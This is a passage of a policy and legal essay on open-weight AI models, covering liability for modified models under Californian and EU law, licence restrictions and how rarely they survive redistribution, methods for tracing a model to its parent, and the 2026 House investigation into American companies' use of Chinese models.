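That threshold was 30% of the smallest training run the bill covered, similar to the EU's one-third rule. Below the threshold, where nearly all modifications fall, SB 1047 held the original developer responsible, while the EU's guidelines leave it unclear whether anyone is.

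In practice, the bill would have required a developer planning to release weights to consider what a capable attacker could do to them with up to $10 million. OpenAI ran a similar test on GPT-OSS a year later, though no law required it. The bill would also have required developers to be able to shut down a model, but only the copies they controlled.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that the bill singled out models by size and cost, when a smaller specialised model might be just as dangerous, and ignored where people used them. He did not reject the idea that a developer might be held responsible for modified versions of its model, but the legislature left that idea out of SB 53, which it passed the following year.

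SB 53 counts later training towards its threshold of 10^26 operations, including training that a developer applies to an earlier model. Someone who modifies a model could therefore become a frontier developer, but Composer 2's estimated total is only about a quarter of that threshold. In California and New York, only the state can sue over a breach of these laws, so an injured person has to rely on ordinary tort law, which covers compensation for wrongful harm.

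Since January 2026, another Californian law, AB 316, has prevented anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care or that someone else was to blame, so the law leaves open how to divide responsibility between a developer and a modifier.

In a negligence claim against the original developer, the injured person would have to show that the developer released the model carelessly and that this led to the harm. The developer would reply that someone else removed the safeguard and a criminal used the modified model. Courts often accept that a deliberate crime breaks the chain of causation, but generally not when the risk of that crime is what made the conduct careless. Researchers have shown repeatedly that a little fine-tuning removes refusals, so a developer could hardly claim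 that the removal was unforeseeable.

Product liability can apply without proof of carelessness, but traditionally only if the product reaches the injured person without substantial change. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastics machine, and New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not responsible for the resulting defect. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a supermarket worker lost a hand in a meat grinder whose guard was missing. The same court held that a manufacturer may still have a duty to warn about the danger of removing a guard, even if it is not liable for the design.

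An open-weight model whose refusals somebody has trained away resembles the grinder. The analogy suggests that a developer faces less legal risk if it warns users that fine-tuning can weaken the model's safeguards. The analogy is weaker when the victim isn't the user, because a warning on a download page doesn't protect a hospital that someone attacks with the model.

It is also unsettled whether a model is a product. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot app, brought after a teenager's suicide, to proceed. The judge also let a claim continue against Google as the alleged supplier of a component, the underlying language model. The parties later settled, so no appeal court reviewed the reasoning. The complaint alleged that Google had played a substantial part in integrating its technology into the app.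 A laboratory that only publishes weights does not integrate them into an app, so a claimant would have to show that the weights themselves were defective when the laboratory released them.

### Compensation in the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive and defines software, including AI systems, as a product, which had long been disputed. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

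Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then makes it available on the market counts as a manufacturer. A modification is substantial if product safety law defines it that way. Where that law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and also creates or increases a hazard. This test does not depend on the amount of computation used, so training a medical assistant on forty thousand examples that teach it to stop recommending a doctor could be a substantial modification, even though it would fall far below the one-third threshold.

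A modifier can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part of the product that the modification did not affect. This could be very difficult with a language model, because fine-tuning can change every weight. It is easier if the modifier used an adapter, because they can remove it and ask the original model the same question. A company that modifies models should therefore keep the exact version it started from and its test results for both versions, or it may be unable to show which faults it inherited.

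The directive exempts free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, and uploading such software to a public repository doesn't by itself count as commercial. A student who publishes a fine-tune of Qwen as a hobby is almost certainly exempt. Alibaba's position is less clear because it also sells cloud services, and a claimant could argue that the many Qwen weights it releases for free are advertising for them. The courts will have to decide whether that makes the release commercial.

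Despite the exemption, an injured person can still sue a manufacturer that builds free software into a commercial product, because the manufacturer is liable for defects in that software. If a German company puts the student's fine-tune into a health app and bad advice from the app injures someone, the company is liable and can't recover any compensation it pays from the student under the directive. The company's terms of service can't exclude its liability to the injured person.

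If the original release was commercial, its developer might share liability as the manufacturer of a component. A component's manufacturer is liable if the component was defective and went into the product within the control of the product's manufacturer. The developer could defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose later, for instance through someone else's fine-tuning. But the directive treats a modification as within a manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorised or consented to it, and an open licence permits everyone to modify the model. This wording leaves room to argue that the fine-tuning was within the developer's control, though a court might well decide that general permission is not enough, because otherwise every open developer would be liable for every derivative.

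The directive covers a limited range of harm. Individuals can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. They cannot claim for property used only for business, and companies cannot claim at all. A firm that loses money because Composer 2 wrote bad code must rely on its contract. Readers also cannot claim because a model misled them about Taiwan, so the directive gives companies little reason to check for political restrictions.

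In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help with claims based on fault. The directive would have given claimants access to evidence about high-risk systems and let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused a system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims outside the product rules, such as many claims over discrimination or purely financial loss, therefore depend largely on each country's own law.

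### Should original developers be liable?

The best argument for holding developers liable is that they make the one decision that affects every copy. Before release, a developer can test whether cheap fine-tuning makes the model dangerous, filter its training data or keep the weights private, but nobody can do any of this for all the copies afterward. The modifier who removes the safeguards may be anonymous or unable to pay, so the victim probably gets nothing unless the developer pays. Liability would also make developers weigh harms that now fall on other people.

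Opponents reply that a developer cannot control what strangers do with a model. During the debate over SB 1047, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that developers can't predict every possible use of a model, and that the bill would make them pull back from open release. The technical evidence partly supports this objection. No published method reliably prevents a determined attacker from removing refusals, and even filtering the training data has given mixed results. If developers had to pay for every harmful derivative, their only safe choice would be to keep capable models closed, which would do considerable harm to hospitals, banks and researchers that need to run models on their own machines.

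Liability would also affect developers unevenly. An American court can easily make Meta or OpenAI pay, but enforcing the same judgment against a laboratory in Beijing with few assets abroad would be slow and might fail. If the law discouraged only Western developers from releasing weights, people would download even more Chinese models, and victims would be no better off. Any national rule has this problem, which is one reason to hold the local deployer liable as well.

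These objections are much stronger against automatic liability than against liability for carelessness. A developer cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse its weights, but it can find out what a few thousand dollars of fine-tuning will do to them. If it tests the model seriously, finds that the altered version adds little to what attackers can already get, and publishes the results, it has a good defence even if someone later causes harm. If it never tests the model, or finds a serious danger and releases the weights anyway, blaming the stranger who did the fine-tuning is a poor excuse. SB 1047's standard of reasonable care was close to this, and the Chinese courts' approach to platforms is based on a similar idea.

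None of this works for political restrictions. DeepSeek's training may lead a Japanese company's chatbot to describe Taiwan as part of China, but that answer causes no injury that a court could compensate, and the developer may have been following Chinese rules. The Japanese company chose the model, can test it and can retrain it at modest cost. It is also the only party in the chain that knows what it promised its customers.

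## What licence terms can carry downstream

Few laws require people who modify a model to keep its original behaviour, but a developer can try to require this through the model's licence. The licence lets others copy, change and use the model, and can set conditions for doing so.

A licence can carry a value downstream only if it restricts use, requires anyone who redistributes the model to pass the restriction on, and provides a remedy for breach. Suppose a developer in Paris releases a model and bans its use for surveillance. A company in Texas fine-tunes the model and republishes it, and a supplier of police software in another country downloads the Texan version. The ban reaches the supplier only if the Texan company was required to include the ban in its own terms and did so. Even then, the ban makes a difference only if the Paris developer discovers a breach and can get a court to act.

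Even a licence that worked perfectly would control only how people use a model. The police supplier could obey the ban on surveillance and still train away all of the model's refusals.

### The main licences compared

The MIT licence, which DeepSeek uses for R1, allows almost anything as long as copies include the copyright notice and the licence text. Apache 2.0, which covers many Qwen models, adds a patent licence and a duty to mark changed files. Neither restricts how people use the model. Both let anyone who modifies the model publish their version on stricter terms, so a company could add a ban on surveillance to its fine-tune of Qwen even though Alibaba doesn't require one.

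Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) combine broad permission to copy and modify with a list of forbidden uses. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) first made the case for them. DeepSeek's *License Agreement* (2023), which covered the first release of V3, closely follows the RAIL pattern. Its bans include military use and fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights. Anyone who passes on the model or a derivative must include the bans in their own terms as "an enforceable provision". Derivatives include student models trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

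DeepSeek's licence gives it only a weak remedy against users who break its restrictions. The copyright permission is "irrevocable", and no clause ends it when someone breaks a restriction. DeepSeek would have to argue that the permission was conditional from the start, so that a user who ignored the restrictions never had it.

Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* similarly require anyone who distributes a model to pass on its restrictions, and they count hosting a model for others as distribution. If a user breaches the terms, Google can end the agreement, and the user must then delete every copy. Like DeepSeek, Google reserves a right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", but it has no way to do this to a file on someone's laptop. These terms now cover only older models. Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 in April 2026, and Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) presents the change as sparing developers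 "prescriptive terms of service".

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) incorporates a separate acceptable use policy. Distributors must supply a copy of the agreement, display "Built with Llama", and put "Llama" at the start of the name of any model they train on Llama's outputs. Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) is the ordinary MIT text plus one sentence about displaying the model's name.

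| Licence | Forbidden uses | What must accompany copies | Remedy in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | None | Copyright notice and licence text | None |
| Apache 2.0 | None | Licence text, notices, marks on changed files | Patent licence ends if the user sues over patents |
| DeepSeek, 2023 (RAIL type) | A list, including military use | The bans, as enforceable terms, and the licence | Right to restrict use, but no termination for breaking a ban |
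| Gemma terms, before Gemma 4 | A separate list, and anything illegal | The bans, as enforceable terms, and the agreement | Termination and deletion |
| Llama 4 | A long list, including military use | The agreement and "Built with Llama" | Termination and deletion |
| Moonshot's modified MIT | None | As for MIT, plus the model's name in very large products | None |

None of these texts requires a derivative to keep refusing what the original refused. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* comes closest by forbidding users to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". Deliberately removing Llama's refusals would probably break this rule, but a company that weakened them by accident while fine-tuning on its customer emails would not break it. The company also has no duty to test its version or to tell Meta what changed.

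Normally, only the developer can enforce a licence. If someone uses Llama to defraud a pensioner in Leeds, the pensioner can't sue for breach of Meta's policy, and Meta doesn't have to sue.

### Do Chinese licences require Chinese values?

No major Chinese open licence appears to require users abroad to keep a model's political restrictions. The closest clause is in *The GLM-130B License*, which covers a research model Zhipu AI released in 2022. It forbids using the model for any act that may "undermine China's national security and national unity". Chinese law governs the licence, and disputes go to a district court in Beijing. *The ChatGLM-6B License*, for a smaller and more popular model, has the same prohibition. Zhipu's later licence for its GLM-4 series has a similar one, though the English text in one user's copy refers to national security and unity without naming China.

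If a Taiwanese developer fine-tuned ChatGLM-6B to argue for independence, a Beijing court might well find a breach of the licence's national unity clause, because the clause is vague and the phrase "national unity" also appears in Article 4 of China's Interim Measures. The judgment would be hard to enforce if the developer had no assets in mainland China. The clause would not require a developer who used it for something else, such as summarising recipes, to keep the model's original refusals.

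The *声明与协议/Terms and Conditions* for the Skywork models, from the Chinese company Kunlun, echo China's regulatory procedure by asking users not to put the model into internet services without "appropriate security reviews and records". The Chinese word translated as "records" is the usual term for a filing with the authorities, as in Article 17 of the Measures. The request isn't limited to services in China, but a company in Brazil has no Chinese filing to make, so "appropriate" presumably means whatever Brazilian law requires.

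DeepSeek's 2023 agreement handles different jurisdictions in a similar way. It bans "inappropriate content subject to applicable regulatory requirements", so Article 4 would apply to a public chatbot in Shanghai and quite different rules to one in Oslo. Tencent's (2025) licence for the image model Hunyuan Image 3.0 forbids uses that disrespect the moral standards "of other countries or regions". Read literally, that could cover a cartoon that offends anyone in any country, and it's hard to imagine a court applying it. Tencent also forbids users to circumvent its "safety guardrails", but doesn't define the term. If it included political refusals, this clause would come closer to preserving them than anything in the other licences.

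Clauses like these have become less common in the best-known Chinese releases. DeepSeek moved to the MIT licence for R1 and for its March 2025 update of V3, and Forkast lists DeepSeek V4 Flash and Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash under MIT. The newer restrictions are mostly commercial. MiniMax's *Non-Commercial License* (2026) requires written permission for commercial use of the company's M2.7 model, and according to Forkast, the terms for Kimi K3 and the largest Qwen3.8 model depend on revenue.

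### The Composer 2 dispute

The best-known dispute over an open-weight licence was about naming the underlying model. *Cursor's Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation* (Tech Newsday, 2026) reports that Cursor launched Composer 2 on 19 March 2026 without naming Kimi K2.5, and that a developer found the identifier "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast" in the product's traffic less than a day later.

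Moonshot's licence has a display condition that applies above 100 million monthly users or 20 million dollars in monthly revenue. Cursor's reported revenue was above the limit, but its interface displayed only "Composer 2". In *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a user asked Cursor why it had left out the Kimi name. Moonshot at first raised concerns about a possible breach. On 20 March it announced that the use was authorised through Fireworks AI, and Cursor acknowledged that it had built on Kimi K2.5.

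Moonshot's announcement ended the dispute before anyone tested the clause. A model's owner can offer the same weights to a customer on private terms, and the public licence may then not apply to that customer. The terms of this partnership aren't public, so it is unclear whether they waived the display requirement or Moonshot chose not to complain.

The episode suggests that publicity can make a company credit its supplier within days. It has little bearing on values, because Cursor could have trained the model to take any position on Taiwan and still complied with the licence by displaying the name. Cursor's use of the model was also unusually easy to discover, because Cursor left the evidence in traffic its customers could read. A firm that used a model for banned surveillance on its own servers might leave no evidence that an outsider could find.

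Willison (2026) notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, no longer uses the modified MIT licence.

### How often the terms disappear

Most open models have no use restrictions that redistribution could remove. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) found Responsible AI Licences on 12.1% of the models on Hugging Face and open-source licences on 61.5%. Use of Responsible AI Licences had grown quickly before that, reaching 41,700 repositories by January 2024, according to *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024). Developers have added, removed and rewritten clauses, so readers can't tell from a licence's name which uses it forbids.

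When a model's licence does contain restrictions, the licences of software built on the model seldom include them. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced popular models into 136,375 projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They checked 362,424 links between a model and a project that used it and judged that 35.5% broke the model's licence, nearly always because the project had a permissive licence without the model's restrictions. Only 0.4% of the links from models with AI-specific licences led to a project that kept a licence of that kind.

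The 35.5% figure depends heavily on how the team interpreted AI-specific licences. The share fell to 3.2% when they used the European Commission's compatibility table, which was designed for ordinary software and doesn't account for such licences.

In *Don't Trust the Label*, the same group (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) later followed 232,270 chains from a training dataset through a model to an application. AI-specific terms survived 4.2% of the steps from model to application, while permissive licences survived the whole chain 95.1% of the time. Of the 321 applications with a known licence that used StarCoder, a code-writing model with use restrictions, 314 had dropped its terms. The rise from 0.4% to 4.2% probably doesn't mean compliance improved, because the later study covered only models that disclose their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face.

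Both studies probably overstate how many programmers break the rules. The researchers identified applications by finding code that loads a model. Many such programs don't contain the weights but download them from Hugging Face, where the original licence is still displayed. A programmer who puts an MIT licence on their own code has not necessarily relicensed the model. Still, someone who reads only the application's licence won't learn of any ban on surveillance in the model's licence.

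A relabelled fine-tune is a more serious problem because it contains the original model's weights. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) compared 320,065 pairs of parent and child models on Hugging Face and found that the child had a different licence in 14.98% of them, usually one with fewer restrictions. Child models that dropped the Gemma licence most often used Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains Google's bans. In many of the unchanged pairs, both models had a permissive licence that restricted nothing, so the study doesn't show that 85% of restrictions survive.

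Developers often fail to meet even the simple conditions of permissive licences. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, audited 28,724 chains in which the dataset, model and application all had permissive labels. Of the models, 95.8% lacked the full licence text. Where a model did include the text and a copyright notice, only 5.75% of the applications kept the notice. Since so few developers keep a short notice, which takes little effort to copy, they are unlikely to pass on a long list of forbidden uses.

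A company that wants to know which terms apply to a derivative should therefore follow the links to each earlier model and read those licences too, rather than rely on the label.

### Enforcement in practice

No court appears to have enforced a use restriction in a model licence. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt and colleagues warn rights holders that "a restrictive license is not enforcement". Developers' acceptable use policies resemble those of websites and social media platforms, which Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) describes as unevenly enforced.

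Courts have enforced other conditions in software licences. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an American appeals court held that a company could be liable for copyright infringement for ignoring the attribution terms of free model-railway software. Jewitt and colleagues also cite a Milan court's ruling that breaking the terms of one permissive licence cancels the permission retroactively and turns commercial distribution into infringement.

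A ban on particular uses is harder to enforce through copyright. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), another American appeals court considered a computer game whose terms banned programs that play it automatically. It held that players who used them broke their contract but did not infringe copyright, because the ban didn't protect any of copyright's exclusive rights, such as copying. A ban on surveillance looks similar. This affects the remedy, because damages for breach of contract normally compensate for the owner's loss. A developer that gives its weights away would struggle to prove a loss, though it could still ask for a court order to stop the banned use.

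Meta's ban on military use has had the most public test. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutions under the People's Liberation Army, had built a military intelligence tool called ChatBIT on an early Llama model. Meta replied that any such use was unauthorised and contrary to its policy. Meta isn't known to have sued, and a Californian court order would have had little effect on a Chinese military institute that already had the model's weights.

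Within days, Meta announced that it would make Llama available to American defence agencies and their contractors. TechRadar named Lockheed Martin among the partners and contrasted the decision with the ban. Meta kept the ban in its policy for Llama 4 the following year. As with Composer 2, the owner could make an exception for a partner it had chosen, so a government could rely on Meta's licence to keep Llama out of weapons only as long as Meta chose not to allow that use.

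### Copyright and contract

A developer can enforce copyright against anyone who copies its work, even if they never agreed to a licence. But it isn't clear that copyright protects weights. American law requires a human author, and a training program calculates the weights from data without anyone choosing them. Developers can argue that their engineers make creative choices when they select the data, design the model and decide how to train it. That argument seems stronger for a small, carefully chosen fine-tuning set than for pretraining on a large part of the internet, where the engineers' choices affect the weights only indirectly. European copyright law also requires an author's own intellectual creation, although the EU's separate protection for databases might cover some of the developer's investment.

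Meta has acted as if copyright applies to model weights. It sent takedown notices in 2023 after copies of the first LLaMA leaked, but a takedown notice is only a claim, and no court appears to have settled whether copyright covers weights.

If copyright doesn't protect the weights, the developer has to rely on contract, which binds only people who agreed to it. Meta and Google therefore treat use of the model as acceptance of their terms, and Google's terms apply to Gemma "regardless of the source that you obtained it from". Courts don't always accept this. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), an American court applying Californian law refused to hold people to the terms of free software they had downloaded, because they would have seen those terms only by scrolling below the download button. Californian law also governs the Llama and Gemma terms.

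Suppose someone fine-tunes an older Gemma model and uploads it under an MIT licence, and a company in Denver uses it for something Google forbids. If copyright protects the weights, the company has no valid permission, because the uploader couldn't give away Google's rights. If copyright doesn't protect them, Google probably has no claim against the company, which never saw the terms. Google could sue the uploader for breaching the duty to pass on the terms, if it can identify them. Several rounds of copying often separate the people most likely to ignore a restriction from anyone who accepted it.

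### The EU exemption

Use restrictions may also disqualify a developer from the EU AI Act's open-source exemption, which removes some paperwork but requires a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. The standard definition of open source doesn't allow bans on particular fields of use. The European Open Source AI Index records that Llama 4's licence is not a recognised open-source licence. Llama 4 would have trouble qualifying even without its list of forbidden uses, because companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission, and Meta withholds the rights to its multimodal models from companies based in the EU.

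A narrow ban, such as one on building biological weapons, is more likely to be compatible with the exemption, since it leaves nearly every user free to do what they want. But a cautious developer may prefer to avoid the question by choosing Apache 2.0, so the exemption gives developers a small incentive to drop terms meant to prevent misuse.

### The case for licences

Supporters of use restrictions can accept much of this and still argue that licences influence the companies that matter most. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* points out that lawyers at software companies routinely check licences before engineers may use outside code. A bank or cloud provider has assets to lose and customers who ask questions, so it may avoid a forbidden use even if it doubts a court would enforce the ban. A licence also gives a repository a reason to remove a model without waiting for a court.

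There is some evidence that companies pay attention to licences. Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem* reports that unfamiliar, custom licences create friction and legal barriers, while standard ones make it easier to put a model into production. Google seems to have reached the same conclusion when it moved Gemma to Apache 2.0.

Forkast goes further and argues that Kimi K3's custom licence has held down its downloads, at 2.78 million against 4.65 million for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Its own figures don't support this very well. GLM-5.3-Flash has an MIT licence and only 441,000 downloads, and Kimi K3 is a 1.56-terabyte file that few people could run under any licence.

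The argument is weakest when a small developer has to enforce a licence against a large company. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* concedes that an independent developer with little money would struggle to do this. Large companies may be less careful about following a licence from a university group than one from Meta or Google, which can afford to sue.

A licence term that excludes a territory can have legal force even against a company that never agreed to it. Tencent's licence for Hunyuan Image 3.0 excludes the EU, the UK and South Korea. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that builds the model into a product for Europeans anyway becomes the model's provider because of that exclusion. This effect comes from the law, so it doesn't depend on whether the company accepted Tencent's terms or whether copyright protects the weights.

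## How released models are traced, withdrawn and restricted

A ban, a recall or a purchasing rule that names a model works only if people can still recognise the model after someone has renamed or retrained it. Tracing a model lets testers identify which parent to compare it with, but doesn't show what values it has now.

### Tracing a model to its parent

Most tracing relies on what the uploader declares. A model's page on Hugging Face has a field for the model it was built from, and the site uses these entries to build family trees. Uploaders can leave the field blank, and Hugging Face does little to verify what they enter. Composer 2 has no Hugging Face page because Cursor never published its weights.

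Someone who has the files can check the declaration, most simply by comparing hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. Two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical, so a renamed copy is easy to spot. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so this method misses every full fine-tune and quantised copy.

The tokeniser usually survives such changes. It splits text into the fragments a model processes, and each developer's tokeniser tends to have its own list of fragments in its own order. Fine-tuners seldom replace it, because the model would have to relearn what the fragments mean. A matching tokeniser is a good lead but doesn't prove descent, because developers also borrow each other's tokenisers. TinyLlama, for example, uses Llama 2's tokeniser but was trained from scratch.

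Comparing the weights gives much stronger evidence. Training starts from random weights, so the units in each layer end up in an arbitrary order that fine-tuning normally preserves. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) uses this to test whether two models came from separate training runs. The test shuffles one model's units many times and measures how often a shuffled version resembles the other model as closely as the original does. If that almost never happens, the two models very probably share an origin.

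The test identified every related pair among 21 open models. It even worked on Llemma, a mathematics model built by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself. But someone who wants to hide a model's origin can shuffle the units too, which defeats the basic test without changing the model's answers. A second version of the test resists shuffling by matching units according to how they respond to text, though its probabilities are less exact.

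A customer who rents access to a model can't see its weights and has to trace its origin by comparing outputs. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, measured how similar a suspect model's outputs were to those of a possible parent, and used unrelated models to estimate how much similarity to expect by chance. They tried this on more than 600 models. The test found 80% to 90% of the derivatives, and 90% to 95% of the models it identified as derivatives were correctly identified.

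The largest of those models had 4 billion parameters, while Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion, so the accuracy for large commercial models is uncertain. A larger share of matches would also be false alarms if an agency screened many products and few of them were derived from Chinese models. A match is a good reason to question a supplier, but it isn't enough on its own to justify ending a contract.

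Most of these methods cannot trace a distilled model to its teacher. DeepSeek built one of the small models it distilled from R1 on Llama, so that model's tokeniser and weights can be traced to Meta but show no sign of R1. Comparing outputs might reveal some resemblance to the teacher, but may not be as accurate.

| Method | What the tester needs | A renamed copy | A student built on another base |
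|---|---|---|---|
| Declared parent | The model's page | Missed if the uploader leaves the field blank | Missed unless the uploader names the teacher |
| File hash | Both sets of files | Found if the files are unchanged | Missed |
| Tokeniser | Both tokenisers | Usually found | Leads to the student's base |
| Weights | Both sets of weights | Found, unless someone has disguised them | Leads to the student's base |
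| Outputs | Access to both models | Usually found | Uncertain |

### What repositories and hosts have done

A repository can take down a model's page in minutes, but by then other people usually have copies. In April 2024 a Microsoft team withdrew its WizardLM-2 models from Hugging Face shortly after releasing them, explaining that it had missed a toxicity test required before release. The licence allowed anyone to redistribute the models, and users soon uploaded their copies.

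In June 2022 Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, which a YouTuber had trained on a message board notorious for racist posts, because it judged that the model could do harm. Copies remained on the Internet Archive. In August 2024 Runway, one of the companies behind the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5, deleted it from Hugging Face without giving a public reason. Stanford researchers had earlier found child abuse images in the dataset that the model's training images came from. But a mirror of the model appeared on Hugging Face.

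Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that generate images of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. 404 Media later found that users had moved more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face.

These removals probably reduced casual use, since most people don't search for a mirror, but they did little to stop anyone determined to find the files. None of the removals concerned political values, and no repository appears to have removed a Chinese model because of its political restrictions.

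Cloud hosts have more power over the largest models. Few customers can run Kimi K3 themselves, so most of its American users would lose access if every American host dropped it. Dropping a small Qwen model would hardly affect its users, because it runs on a laptop. Moonshot also has some control over who hosts Kimi K3. According to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, the model's licence requires a hosting business with more than 20 million dollars in annual revenue to sign a separate agreement before offering it.

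Hosts don't seem to check much before they offer a Chinese model. According to Just Security, Microsoft is the only major provider to claim publicly that it tested one, DeepSeek's R1. Microsoft now warns in its documentation that models it does not sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft" and leaves the safety evaluation to the customer.

### The House investigation

In April 2026 the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China began investigating American companies' use of Chinese models. They wrote first to Airbnb and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, and in July to the delivery company DoorDash. Their chairmen, the Republicans Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the findings on 20 November.

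Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The Anysphere model at issue was Composer 2.

Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families, counting only those on which it had spent at least $5,000 for computing and serving. The company's co-founder had earlier posted about giving lower-level AI work to Kimi K2.6, according to Quartz (2026).

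Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid any Chinese developer, so sales figures would not have revealed their use of Chinese models. The chairmen instead cite downloads from the leading repository, 41% of which were of Chinese models over the preceding year. That share indicates the models' popularity but doesn't identify the companies or products that depend on them.

In their foreword, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee warn that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products. They say each product carries "the original model's training and behavior" without disclosing its origin. They are right about the missing disclosure, as Composer 2 showed. Their claim about behaviour is too strong, since Perplexity's version of R1 and some Japanese derivatives of Qwen did not refuse political questions in tests.

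The chairmen compare Chinese models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which spread through American networks because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. DoorDash's evidence suggests that models would be easier to replace. The company estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take up to six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Replacing a deeply embedded model might still be expensive, particularly if a company had fine-tuned it on years of its own data.

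The report makes twelve recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists the main ones. The chairmen want an American programme to build open-weight models, a provenance standard, and an "AI bill of materials" so that buyers know which models a product contains. They also want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically and to bar them from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Bot Mutiny adds that the ban would also cover federal systems, with narrow waivers.

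A bill of materials would be the most useful of these to a buyer, who could look up the parent model and test both. It would have revealed Composer 2's base model on launch day. But a supplier can list only what it knows, and it may have bought a model that someone else had renamed. Buyers would need to compare the models' outputs or weights to check the list. The two chairmen's recommendations have no legal force unless Congress or an agency adopts them.

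### The case for leaving open weights alone

Four months before the House report, 25 companies and organisations published a letter defending open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026). The original signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and Perplexity. OpenAI signed later, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. Microsoft's copy of the letter also lists Amazon and the chip maker AMD.

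The signatories accept that developers lose control of the weights after release and that "modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse". They still argue against prohibition, because attackers will use advanced AI anyway and defenders need models of similar ability, and because open weights let more people inspect a model and find and fix its flaws. They add that open weights keep prices down and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They ask for protections against demonstrated harms and warn lawmakers against "premature restrictions".

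Many of the signatories have money at stake. Shepard (2026) points out in Fortune that wider use of open models would increase chip sales for companies like Nvidia, and that the letter does not mention China or Moonshot. That omission makes the letter a weak answer to the House chairmen, who also want more American open models and object only to Chinese ones. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance made a similar appeal to lawmakers on 2 December, citing lower AI costs across industries.

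The argument that self-hosting removes some risks is stronger, because it applies directly to Chinese models. A company that runs its own copy controls the model and its customers' data. The committees accept much of this argument. IANS reports that they found user data is much less likely to go straight to China when a company runs the model on American servers.

However, self-hosting does not change the model's trained behaviour. Just Security notes that a locally hosted model still repeats Communist Party talking points, and that Estonia's foreign intelligence service found R1 distorting facts about the Baltic states. Self-hosting also does not fix any weakness to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads. A company can reduce these problems by testing and retraining its copy, which an app user cannot do.

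The Just Security article supports restrictions but concludes that a rushed ban would fail, partly because no ban can recall weights that people have already downloaded. It proposes that the government first test the models and publish the results, then write standards, and use both to justify narrower limits. This sequence seems sensible for political restrictions too. The evidence on derivatives varies so much that a ban by country of origin would exclude some models with no measurable restriction and miss distilled ones whose origin nobody had declared.

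### What American law restricts

The main federal ban now in force is section 1532 of the defence policy act Congress passed in December 2025. It requires the Pentagon to exclude and remove certain foreign AI and bars contractors from using it, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). The Secretary of Defense can grant waivers case by case, such as for scientific research.

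Section 1532 defines the banned AI mainly by who developed it. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* lists AI developed by DeepSeek, its parent company High Flyer, and entities associated with High Flyer. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* explains that the ban also covers systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea more generally. Because the definition doesn't depend on an app or a server, it covers DeepSeek's weights even when a contractor runs them on its own machines in the United States.

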